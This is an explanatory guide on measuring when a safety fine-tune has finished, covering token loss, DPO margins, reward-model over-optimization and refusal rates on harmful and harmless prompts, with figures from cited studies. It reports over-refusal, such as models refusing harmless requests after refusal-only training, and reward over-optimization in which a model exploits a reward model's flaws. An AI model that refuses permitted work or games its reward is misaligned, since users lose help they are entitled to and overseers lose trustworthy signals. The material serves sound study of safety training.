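# How to Tell Whether a Safety Fine-Tune Has Finished Learning

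## What safety fine-tuning trains, and what "finished" can mean

A safety fine-tune is extra training, given late in a chatbot's development, that is meant to make a language model decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The base model continues text well but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them. Later rounds of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that is supposed to refuse harmful requests. However, people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or manipulations that get a safety-trained model to give help it was trained to refuse. The developer therefore has to decide when the training is done, and the available measurements can support different answers.

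### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, the text is "The study found that", and "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

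Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that produce these probabilities, to lower a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 8% has a loss of 2.53, one with 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a certain one has a loss of zero. Barolo calls the loss the model's "surprise". An algorithm called the optimiser changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the loss.

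### Three training signals

Fine-tuning is more training of this sort on a smaller, chosen set of data. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting which data went into post-training, describes the usual recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the loss is the same as in the original training, except that prompt tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type. In a safety fine-tune, the loss measures how closely the model's probabilities match the exact wording of a particular refusal, so a model that would decline in other words still incurs a loss.

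Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Write Δ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this stage, which the trainer measures against a frozen copy called the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays tied to the reference. At the outset both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Now suppose that β is 0.1 and that training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The bracket equals 20, the loss drops to 0.13, and the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely than before. Only the gap counts. Lambert describes this fall in both probabilities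 as one of the core issues with the method.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and something else scores them. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. The optimiser then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most such setups also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to stop the model drifting too far from where it started.

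### One harmful and one harmless request

Suppose one user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and another asks how to kill a Linux process, the usual term for stopping a running program. In an SFT dataset, the developer pairs the email request with a short refusal and the Linux question with an explanation. At first, the model might give the refusal's opening words a probability of 2% after the email request, a loss of 3.9. Some hundreds of examples later, it gives them 95%, a loss of 0.05, and nearly always declines.

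Most requests that users send will not be in the training data. The behaviour spreads to them because the same weights process every request. An update that makes refusal more likely after the email request also makes it more likely after requests that the network represents in a similar way. Nobody specifies which requests those are. Breaking into a neighbour's bank account is probably among them. The Linux question may be too, since it shares a verb with requests for violence, and the harmless training example is included to counter this. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, found with five models that refusals spread to nearly everything without such examples. Lambert quotes an early chatbot's answer to the Linux question, which declined to help harm processes "or any other living being", and attributes such failures more to the developers'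 choices of data and to deployment settings than to the training method.

The other two signals treat the same requests differently. In the DPO data of Zbib and colleagues, 10,000 harmful pairs rank a refusal above a harmful answer, while 10,000 benign pairs rank one helpful answer above either another helpful answer or a refusal. Under reinforcement learning, the model would write several replies to each request, and a good reward model would score a refusal highest for the email account request and lowest for the Linux request.

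### Measuring the changed behaviour

Two rates describe the result. The harmful-prompt refusal rate, H, is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The benign refusal rate, B, is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and a high B is called over-refusal. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has an H of 100%. Zbib and colleagues measured both on 12,077 human-written Arabic prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, their selected SFT run raised H from 69.9% to 92.4% and B from 8.3% to 18.6%. At 18.6%, the model refuses about 2,000 of the 10,823 harmless prompts.

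Only some of the remaining 7.6% of harmful prompts produced harmful answers. Human annotators read 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, and judged 25 of them harmful or enabling. Nine were refusals that leaked some of the content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. Attack success rate (ASR) should therefore be defined separately, as the share of harmful test prompts that yield a harmful answer under a stated test condition and according to a stated judge.

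Attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the prompts tested and the training signal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on safety examples with written-out reasoning. Its ASR was 7.9% on one set of harmful prompts and 38.6% on another, with the same program judging both. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT left an ASR of 34.3% on the easier set, while ORPO, a preference method related to DPO, left 1.2%. ORPO also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts that look alarming, at 34.4% against 59.6% for SFT. The comparison is imperfect because ORPO needs paired responses, so Nguyen and colleagues had to train it on a different and smaller mix of data.

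Developers take such measurements at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. They test each checkpoint on a held-out set of prompts that they kept out of training. According to Lambert, teams often try several learning rates (the size of the optimiser's steps) and keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out tests. Because they chose that checkpoint for its score, the score is slightly inflated, and a fair final test needs prompts that played no part in the choice.

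A held-out set can still closely resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the requests in training and those the model meets later. Zbib and colleagues drew their harmful training prompts from a machine translation into Modern Standard Arabic, then tested on Arabizi, the informal Arabic that people type in Latin letters. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.3% of the harmful Arabizi prompts, up from 30.0% before training but far below 92.4%. The Arabizi test used different underlying prompts, and the automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the script.

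### Three claims inside one word

A developer who calls a safety fine-tune finished may be making any of three claims.

- **Convergence:** the optimiser has stopped improving its objective.
- **Coverage:** the behaviour holds across the intended range of harms, languages and phrasings, with harmless requests still getting answers.
- **Persistence:** the behaviour survives pressure, such as disguised or repeated requests, and survives later training.

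Training can converge without achieving coverage or persistence, as in this invented example. A developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, all of them single questions in plain English. The loss falls to 0.02 per token and stays there. On new questions of the same kind, the model refuses 98 of 100 harmful ones and 3 of 100 harmless ones. But when a tester asks 100 harmful questions in Swahili, the model refuses only 40. A shop later fine-tunes the model on conversations about order tracking, with nothing harmful in them, and the refusal rate on harmful questions in plain English drops from 98% to 70%.

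The developer could not have detected this problem from the loss. The rules "refuse requests for harm" and "refuse short English questions that contain certain alarming words" might give the same answers to all 2,000 training prompts, and the loss would then be the same for both. More steps on the same data would hardly help, because the updates shrink as the loss falls.

Even convergence takes care to establish, because developers commonly reduce the learning rate steadily over a run, as Lambert notes. The learning curve (loss plotted against training steps) therefore tends to flatten towards the end whether or not the model has more to learn.

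The objective can also improve while the behaviour gets worse, even on the training prompts. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO runs meant only to make two models refuse. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers in a pair were often refusals. As the loss fell, probability moved away from the preferred refusals as well, as in the DPO example above. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

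Coverage has no meaning until someone specifies the intended range and the acceptable rates. The training data may set a narrower range than the developer has in mind. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labelers and almost entirely English data among the limitations of one instruction-tuning effort. Zbib and colleagues used an H of at least 90% as an illustrative target and stress that it is not a universal standard. Raising the target to 95% added between 7.8 and 23.4 points to B in the models that could reach it. One model, Fanar, passed 90% in two of three runs that differed only in their random seed, so whether a model near the threshold counts as "finished" depends partly on chance.

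Persistence concerns what happens after the developer stops the fine-tune, so measuring the final checkpoint's ordinary answers can't establish it. Later training can undo some of what the model learned even when that training isn't hostile and is related to safety. When Zbib and colleagues followed SFT with DPO, Qwen2.5-3B's H fell from 92.8% to 86.1%, although half of the new pairs favoured refusal. Its B also fell, so some developers would accept the trade.

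### Underfitting and overfitting

Underfitting and overfitting are older machine learning terms for two ways training can go wrong. A model underfits when it fails to learn the pattern in the training data, so it makes errors even on prompts like those in training. It overfits when it learns features peculiar to the training data, so it performs much better on that data than on new prompts. A developer can tell the two apart by comparing error rates on three groups of prompts, as in the invented figures below.

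| Condition | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 30% | 31% | 45% |
| Overfitting | 1% | 25% | 40% |
| Good fit, narrow coverage | 1% | 2% | 60% |

An error here is either helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Counting only the harmful requests would make a model that refuses everything look perfectly fitted in all three columns.

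The bottom row causes misunderstandings because "new prompts" can mean two things. The model with the Swahili problem belongs in this row. It neither underfits nor overfits if the term means new prompts of the same kind, but it has overfitted to plain English if the term covers everything users might send. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets by compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Accuracy per step on the changed task fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT and rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. Lambert calls the SFT result memorisation, though SFT did improve performance on the original task. Navigation is very different from refusal, so the numbers may not carry over, but "overfitted" is ambiguous in both cases.

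Lambert also distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization, in which a model improves at the measured objective, even on new prompts, while that objective diverges from what the developer wanted. If a reward model scored cautious answers too highly, for example, the model would refuse more and more Linux questions while its reward rose on both training and held-out prompts, with no gap between the two to reveal the problem.

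## Loss on held-out harmful requests

To measure loss on held-out harmful requests, a developer needs only a set of harmful prompts kept out of training, each paired with a written safe answer. The loss is calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. This is one of the easiest measurements to take at a checkpoint, because the model doesn't have to write a reply and nobody has to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal.

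### From tokens to harm categories

Call the prompt x and the tokens of its safe answer y₁ to y_T. The loss on token number t is

ℓ_t = −log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives this token after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the safe answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on the whole prompt is the average over its answer,

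L(x) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T

and the loss on a harm category, such as fraud or weapons, is the average of L(x) over the prompts in that category. SFT lowers the same kind of loss on the training prompts.

This calculation uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the earlier tokens of the written answer, whatever it would have generated itself. The loss on token 20 of a refusal therefore measures how well the model predicts that token after seeing the first 19 tokens of the refusal, even if it would have started writing the harmful instructions on its own.

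The average loss also depends on how the prompts are weighted. Suppose that 90 held-out prompts have 20-token refusals with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and 10 have 200-token answers that steer the user to something safe, with a loss of 0.3 nats per token. Averaging by prompt gives 1.83. Pooling all the tokens gives 1.11, because the 10 long answers supply more than half of them. Both figures are correct, but a developer who switches from the first method to the second between checkpoints will see the loss fall even if the model hasn't changed.

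### Decisive tokens and missing categories

In an invented example, a refusal is 40 tokens long. Before training, the loss is 4 nats on each of the first 3 tokens and 0.4 nats on each of the other 37. The later tokens already have low loss because a refusal is fairly predictable once it has begun. The table compares these losses with two possible results of training.

| Model | First 3 tokens, each | Other 37 tokens, each | Mean loss |
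|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Has learned the opening | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Has learned only the later wording | 4.0 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, the mean loss falls from 0.67 to 0.38, which looks like a moderate improvement, but the probability of the three opening tokens rises from about 6 in a million to 74%. In the bottom row, that probability doesn't change, yet the mean is slightly lower than in the middle row, so a developer who compared only the means would pick the wrong checkpoint.

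Real measurements have the same lopsided shape. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measured the loss of one fixed sentence, "I can't fulfill that request.", on 658 harmless instructions given to a safety-trained model. The loss averaged 24.5 nats for the whole sentence, of which 22.3 came from the words "I can't". On reworded versions that made the model more inclined to refuse, the average loss dropped from 3.5 nats per token to 1.2. The model still didn't visibly refuse any of the reworded instructions, which is why the researchers had selected these 658. The loss can therefore fall a long way while the model continues to answer.

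With enough held constant, however, the loss tracks behaviour. In another test, Wang and colleagues built four sets of 100 reworded harmless prompts from the same originals. The average loss on a fixed refusal sentence was 1.19, 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26 nats per token on the four sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts. The loss is therefore a usable gauge for one model and one sentence, but someone has to generate replies at least once to learn which loss corresponds to which refusal rate.

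Averaging over prompts can hide a different failure, in which the model never learns to refuse one category of harmful request. Suppose that category makes up 10% of the held-out prompts. Its loss stays at 0.67 while the loss on the rest falls to 0.38, so the overall mean is 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.41. That is 0.03 above the mean for a model that learned every category, and a slight change in how the refusals are worded could produce the same gap. The difference is much larger when the loss is broken down by category, at 0.67 for the unlearned category and 0.38 for the rest. On the opening tokens alone, the figures are 4.0 and 0.1. The breakdown needs no extra model runs, since the token losses have already been computed.

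Harm categories whose safe answers differ in length and style have different losses for reasons unrelated to learning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran about a thousand fine-tunes on four commercial tasks whose answers differed up to 23-fold in length. The choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) each explained at most 7%. They therefore compared each run's improvement over the untuned model instead of its absolute loss, and the same correction would work for harm categories.

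### Zero loss on one fixed refusal

Wang and colleagues also produced an extreme case of a bad model with a good loss. They were mainly studying how harmless training data can weaken refusals, and they wanted a control in which the training answers were refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, reworded as above, each paired with "I can't fulfill that request." The training loss was 0.019 by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data) and 0.000 after that.

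The model then refused all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for an ASR of zero. It also refused all 200 held-out harmless instructions, up from 3.0% before training. All 720 replies were identical to the training sentence.

A second control used 154 different refusals, though most rows still contained the fixed sentence. The training loss settled at 0.125, and the model refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions. For 60.5% of them, it produced the fixed sentence word for word.

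The authors did not count either run as a success. Their hypothesis predicted that training towards refusal would leave safety intact, and on the harmful prompts it did. But a model that refuses everything passes any such test, so they concluded that neither control "has discriminating power". They could not tell whether safety survived for the reason they had proposed or because the model had lost the ability to respond selectively. They also note that the runs differed both in whether the answers were refusals and in how varied the answers were, and they report this part of the experiment as "attempted and unresolved". They suggest improving it by using a different refusal for every instruction or mixing in ordinary helpful examples.

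The collapse is not surprising, given that Zbib and colleagues saw refusals spread in much the same way without harmless examples. This run also shows that the loss can reach exactly the value a developer hopes for despite the collapse. Nothing in those 1,000 examples penalised refusing a harmless request, so the model learned the simplest way to bring the loss to zero, which was to refuse regardless of the prompt.

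Another explanation for the gap between 0.000 and 0.125, which applies to any safety fine-tune, is that varied refusals are harder to predict than a single stock refusal. Suppose each answer in a dataset is drawn at random from 100 equally common refusals of 40 tokens each. However long a model trains, its average loss will be at least log(100) = 4.6 nats per answer, or 0.115 per token. With a single refusal, this minimum is zero. A developer who replaces one stock refusal with varied ones will therefore see a higher loss, even though the model may be better.

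The obvious remedy is to also compute the loss on held-out harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. This loss would have been very high in the fixed-refusal run, because a model that always starts with "I can't" assigns almost no probability to the first words of any helpful answer.

### Loss as a signal to stop

A model can keep improving after its loss on held-out data begins to rise. Early stopping, a long-standing rule in machine learning, would end training at that point. OpenAI found an exception with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The held-out loss rose after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward-model score and the ratings from human judges. The team trained for 16 epochs and chose the final checkpoint by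 its reward-model score.

A model's loss on held-out refusals can rise even as the model refuses more reliably. In an invented example, half of the held-out refusals open with "I can't" and half with "Sorry". An early checkpoint gives each opening a probability of 45% and leaves 10% for openings that lead to harmful help. It refuses 90% of the time, and its loss on the opening is 0.80 nats. A later checkpoint gives "I can't" 98%, "Sorry" 1.9%, and the harmful openings 0.1%. It refuses 99.9% of the time, but its loss has risen to 1.99 nats, because the loss is nearly 4 nats on the half of the prompts whose held-out refusal opens with "Sorry", even though either opening is an acceptable refusal.

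*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives the same kind of explanation for models still in pretraining on general text. Their held-out loss rose while their multiple-choice scores improved. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, but a multiple-choice score depends on whether the right answer is more probable than the alternatives, and the gap between the right answer and the alternatives kept widening.

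Later work on fine-tuning has found that held-out loss can worsen while performance improves, and improve while performance worsens. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports the first case in models trained to carry out household and science tasks in text simulations. Their success rate often kept improving after the held-out loss had started to rise, especially on kinds of task absent from training, so the researchers dropped early stopping and trained for a fixed 10 or 30 epochs. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) reports the second case in a model fine-tuned for mathematics with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. Larger learning rates improved the held-out loss but reduced accuracy on school-level problems.

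The best evidence for using held-out loss comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who had a language model grade the output of 224 of their fine-tuned models. For a fixed model, task and tuning method, runs with lower held-out loss tended to get better grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss always got a better grade. The relationship did not hold between model families. On some tasks, untuned Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but still got lower grades.

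Their finding on epochs is also hard to reconcile with InstructGPT's. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, after about two epochs the held-out loss rose, the grades didn't improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions. The data may explain the disagreement. Every training example in that study had already passed the evaluation that later graded the models, so matching the examples closely was nearly the same as doing well. OpenAI's examples came from people who would each have written a good answer differently. Refusals are probably more like OpenAI's examples, since there are many acceptable ways to decline, but none of these studies measured success by whether the model refused harmful requests. Held-out loss seems reasonable for choosing a learning rate within one setup, but it is weak grounds for deciding that a safety fine-tune should stop.

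### Margins and ranking accuracy under DPO

One problem is that the loss on a safe answer doesn't account for the competing harmful answer. DPO data contain both answers, so for each held-out pair the developer can compute the preference margin, β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)], which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that a positive margin means the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

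Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model puts in the right order. One way to measure it is to count the pairs with a positive margin. Suppose a refusal's log-probability rises from −60 to −58 and the harmful answer's falls from −30 to −40. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.2 and the pair counts as correct, although the harmful answer is still about 66 million times as likely as the refusal. The other way is to count the pairs in which the refusal is more likely than the harmful answer. This avoids the problem but favours short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. A brief refusal can therefore outrank a long harmful answer before any safety training.

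The preferred answer's own probability can fall even as the margin grows, as in the earlier DPO example, and neither count shows this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents such falls in a small model, Pythia-410M. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, which does no harm if those replies are other refusals.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The DPO loss is meant to come from a problem that penalizes the model for drifting from the reference on any possible answer. They prove that the same loss also comes from a weaker problem, which penalizes drift only on answers in the dataset. In the best solutions to the weaker problem, every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, ends with at most 1/e (about 37%) of its starting probability. The proof assumes that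 some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward, which is very likely when the dataset has two answers per prompt. It describes ideal solutions, and real training may stop well short of them.

Their experiment suggests that the effect builds up over epochs. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that resists further drops more strongly as a preferred answer's probability falls, only 4.21% of the summaries that lost probability early kept losing it, and the win rate after four epochs was 51.0%. Quality fell along with probability,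 but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, and the experiment tested summaries rather than refusals.

For refusals, the data seem to matter a lot. *Unintentional Unalignment* traces the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, so that training against the rejected answer also makes the preferred one less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have blamed pairs with similar answers, though they measured similarity in different ways. In the simplest demonstration, researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

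The runs in which DPO made two models refuse less had the same flaw on a larger scale, since both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals for more than 70% of their prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop in refusals. It also worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss to keep the probability of the preferred answers from falling. A developer can watch for the problem by plotting the average log-probability of the held-out preferred answers next to the margin.

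Even that check covers only the behaviour in the pairs. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) applied identical DPO, using preference pairs about general helpfulness, to two versions of a small model that differed only in the last stretch of their original training text. On held-out pairs, the two versions had accuracies of 49.3% and 50.0%, no better than guessing, and their margins had grown by similarly small amounts. But their refusal rates on harmful prompts had fallen by 32.2 and 24.0 points. Held-out pairs about safety might have shown some sign of this drop.

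### Rising reward, falling quality

In reinforcement learning, developers usually watch the average reward, which over-optimization can raise while the answers get worse. Suppose a model can reply to harmful requests in three ways. A harmful answer scores −1 and should score −1. A short refusal scores 1.5 and should score 1.0. A refusal with a long moral lecture scores 2.0 but should score only 0.6, because the reward model has learned to score earnest language too highly.

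| Stage (invented figures) | Harmful answer | Short refusal | Lecture | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Middle | 5% | 75% | 20% | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| End | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1.98 | 0.62 |

At first the optimiser mostly removes harmful answers, and both columns improve. Once those answers are nearly gone, the only way left to raise the score is to exploit the reward model's mistake. The measured reward and the refusal rate both rise throughout, so neither curve shows where the developer should have stopped.

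Lambert describes the best-known experiment on this, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in. They used its output to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score peaked and then fell. With larger reward models in that range, the peak came later and the decline was gentler. The setup is artificial because the stand-in only approximates human preferences, and Lambert cautions that real systems diverge somewhat differently.

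The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* repeats John Schulman's list of causes of over-optimization. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly, it may overfit the comparisons it learned from, and the language model may train too hard against it. The usual countermeasure is a KL penalty, which InstructGPT's developers applied at every token to limit over-optimization. Their reward models predicted the choices of people outside the training data only 69.6% of the time, though people agreed with one another only slightly more often, about 73% to 77%.

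A developer can test for overfitting by splitting the comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. Lambert credits this method to Anthropic. The developer then trains the language model against one reward model and uses the other only to score it. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the language model is exploiting quirks of one half of the data. The test can't detect a mistake that both halves share. For example, if the people who made the comparisons preferred responses that lecture the user, both reward models would give those responses high scores.

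Reward can also rise legitimately while refusals decline. Lu and colleagues rewarded two models for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A program can check the answer, so there was no reward model to exploit. Both models went from almost no correct answers to about 59%. Over the same training, refusal on harmful prompts fell 16.9 points in one model and 6.1 in the other, though their accuracy curves were nearly identical.

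## Refusal of harmful and harmless requests over the course of training

Loss, margins and reward measure behaviour only indirectly. A developer can measure it directly by running every checkpoint on two held-out sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and counting the refusals in each. These counts give H and B, respectively. This takes more work than computing a loss, since a judge, usually another model, has to label thousands of replies. The developer needs both counts at every checkpoint, because H also rises when a model becomes more reluctant to answer anything.

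### Reading the (B, H) plane

Each checkpoint can be plotted as a point, with B on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. The ideal model is in the top left corner, where it refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. A model that refuses nothing is at the bottom left, and one that refuses everything is at the top right. Anywhere on the diagonal between these last two, the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often, so its refusals are unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful.

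Random refusal is a useful baseline. In the run that Zbib and colleagues selected for Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate rose to 92.4% on harmful requests (H) and 18.6% on harmless ones (B). Randomly refusing 75% of the requests the original model would answer would produce the same H without any training, but B would be about 77%.

One point dominates another if its B is no higher, its H is no lower, and at least one of the two is better. The tested frontier is the set of tested points that no other tested point dominates. ALLaM, one of the five models in the Arabic study, started at 19.4/86.2 (B/H). Training on 95% harmless and 5% harmful examples took it to 17.7/92.4, which dominates the starting point. A 90/10 mixture gave 24.3/94.8. Both B and H are higher than in the 95/5 result, so neither result dominates the other. A 75/25 mixture gave 27.7/94.4, which is worse than the 90/10 result on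 both measures, so neither measure gives a developer a reason to choose it.

Small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. An 85/15 mixture gave 24.1/94.3 and stays on the frontier only because its B is 0.13 points below that of the 90/10 mixture. With 1,254 harmful test prompts, the 95% interval around an H near 90% extends about 1.5 points each way. That interval does not include errors by the judge. On a balanced subset of responses, the automatic labels gave 16.7/82.0 and human labels gave 23.3/76.7.

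### Training on refusals alone

The Arabic study consisted of 130 training runs. In one set, Zbib and colleagues trained each model only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, to see how quickly it would come to refuse everything. Each step used 32 examples. For comparison, the last column shows the mixture with harmless examples that they selected for each model.

| B / H (%) | Start | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 100 | Selected mixture |
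|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.3 / 86.0 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 16.5 / 92.3 |
| Fanar | 29.2 / 74.6 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 99.9 | 96.2 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 | 97.1 / 100 | 14.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4 / 79.9 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 22.0 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.0 | 9.5 / 72.3 | 15.7 / 85.2 | 23.4 / 90.1 | 37.8 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 100 | 93.7 / 100 | 22.6 / 92.8 |
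| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 74.2 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 38.6 / 98.0 | 65.6 / 99.7 | 85.4 / 99.8 | 94.9 / 100 | 18.6 / 92.4 |

B passed 80% by step 10 (320 examples) in three models and by step 30 in both Qwen models. Most of this change does not show up in H. Between steps 15 and 30, Qwen2.5-7B's H rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, as if training were levelling off, while its B rose from 38.6% to 85.4%.

At step 10, however, the same model was at 18.4/92.0, almost identical to the final result for its selected mixture. Refusal-only data can therefore produce a reasonable checkpoint, but in this run the developer would have had to stop training within a few steps of it. The two smallest differences between methods are in the Qwen models. For ALLaM and Fanar, no measured refusal-only checkpoint came close to the selected mixture.

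Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) got a similar collapse in English. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, they trained six models on five categories of request, such as crime planning and hate speech, with a separate run for each of the 30 pairings. Each run made four passes over about 700 prompts with refusals. On 500 held-out prompts of each kind, H was between 93% and 100%, while B ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%, up from at most 1.4% before training. The harmless prompts weren't borderline. One is a request for three adjectives that describe a day, and its counterpart in the crime category is a request for three words for plotting a heist.

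Kasliwal and colleagues point out that all 30 models would pass an acceptance test that used only harmful prompts. Their method changes only a small set of weights that they identify as important for refusal. In the one run where refusal-only training kept B below 30%, it gave 18.6/99.6, while their method gave 1.2/91.0. Neither result dominates the other under the definition above, because their method's H is 8.6 points lower. They nevertheless describe their method as dominating, and most developers would surely prefer it.

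### Adding harmless examples

The mixtures selected in the Arabic study gave an H of about 90% to 93% and a B of 14% to 23%. Four of the five used 95% harmless examples, while Fanar needed 20% refusals to reach the target. Zbib and colleagues tested more mixtures on some models than on others and did not equalise the amount of training, so the selected mixtures are good settings for these models but do not establish a ratio that works well in general.

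They also saved checkpoints from runs on a mixture of 70% harmless and 30% harmful examples. The step number of each later checkpoint is in brackets.

| Model | Start, B / H (%) | Step 50 | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 39.9 / 98.2 | 25.2 / 93.7 (100) | 19.5 / 92.4 (200) |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.2 / 86.5 | 19.5 / 92.0 (150) | 13.1 / 88.3 (300) |
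| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 35.1 / 96.7 | 42.4 / 97.4 (200) | 37.1 / 96.4 (313) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 24.6 / 93.0 | 36.0 / 95.5 (150) | 35.6 / 96.2 (313) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 26.1 / 95.3 | 39.8 / 97.7 (200) | 32.6 / 96.7 (313) |

ALLaM had its highest measured H at step 50. A developer who stopped there because H had no more to gain would have released a model that refused four in ten harmless prompts. By step 200, B had halved, returning to its starting value, while H was still six points above where it started. Compared with step 50, the model at step 200 answered about 2,200 more of the harmless test prompts but refused about 72 fewer of the harmful ones.

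More training did not help every model. Llama-3-8B's first checkpoint dominated its last, and both Qwen models had their lowest B at step 50. The curves therefore don't support a rule like "train for at least 200 steps".

Some of the variation between runs is due to chance. Zbib and colleagues repeated each selected configuration with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.13 to 0.57 points for B and 0.41 to 1.10 points for H. These are small compared with the changes in the tables, but large enough that Fanar could land above or below a 90% target depending on the seed.

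The study doesn't establish whether the order of the examples matters. The researchers arranged the training files in four ways (harmless first, harmful first, alternating and random) and compared H minus B for 15 combinations of model and mixture. Random order came out best in 4 of the 15, about what chance would produce. The training software also reshuffled the files by default, so the models may never have seen the examples in the intended order. Single runs can also differ widely for unknown reasons. In a later DPO stage, Llama-3-8B ended at 29.5/94.9 with one file order and 74.8/89.3 with another.

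### Why refusals spread to harmless requests
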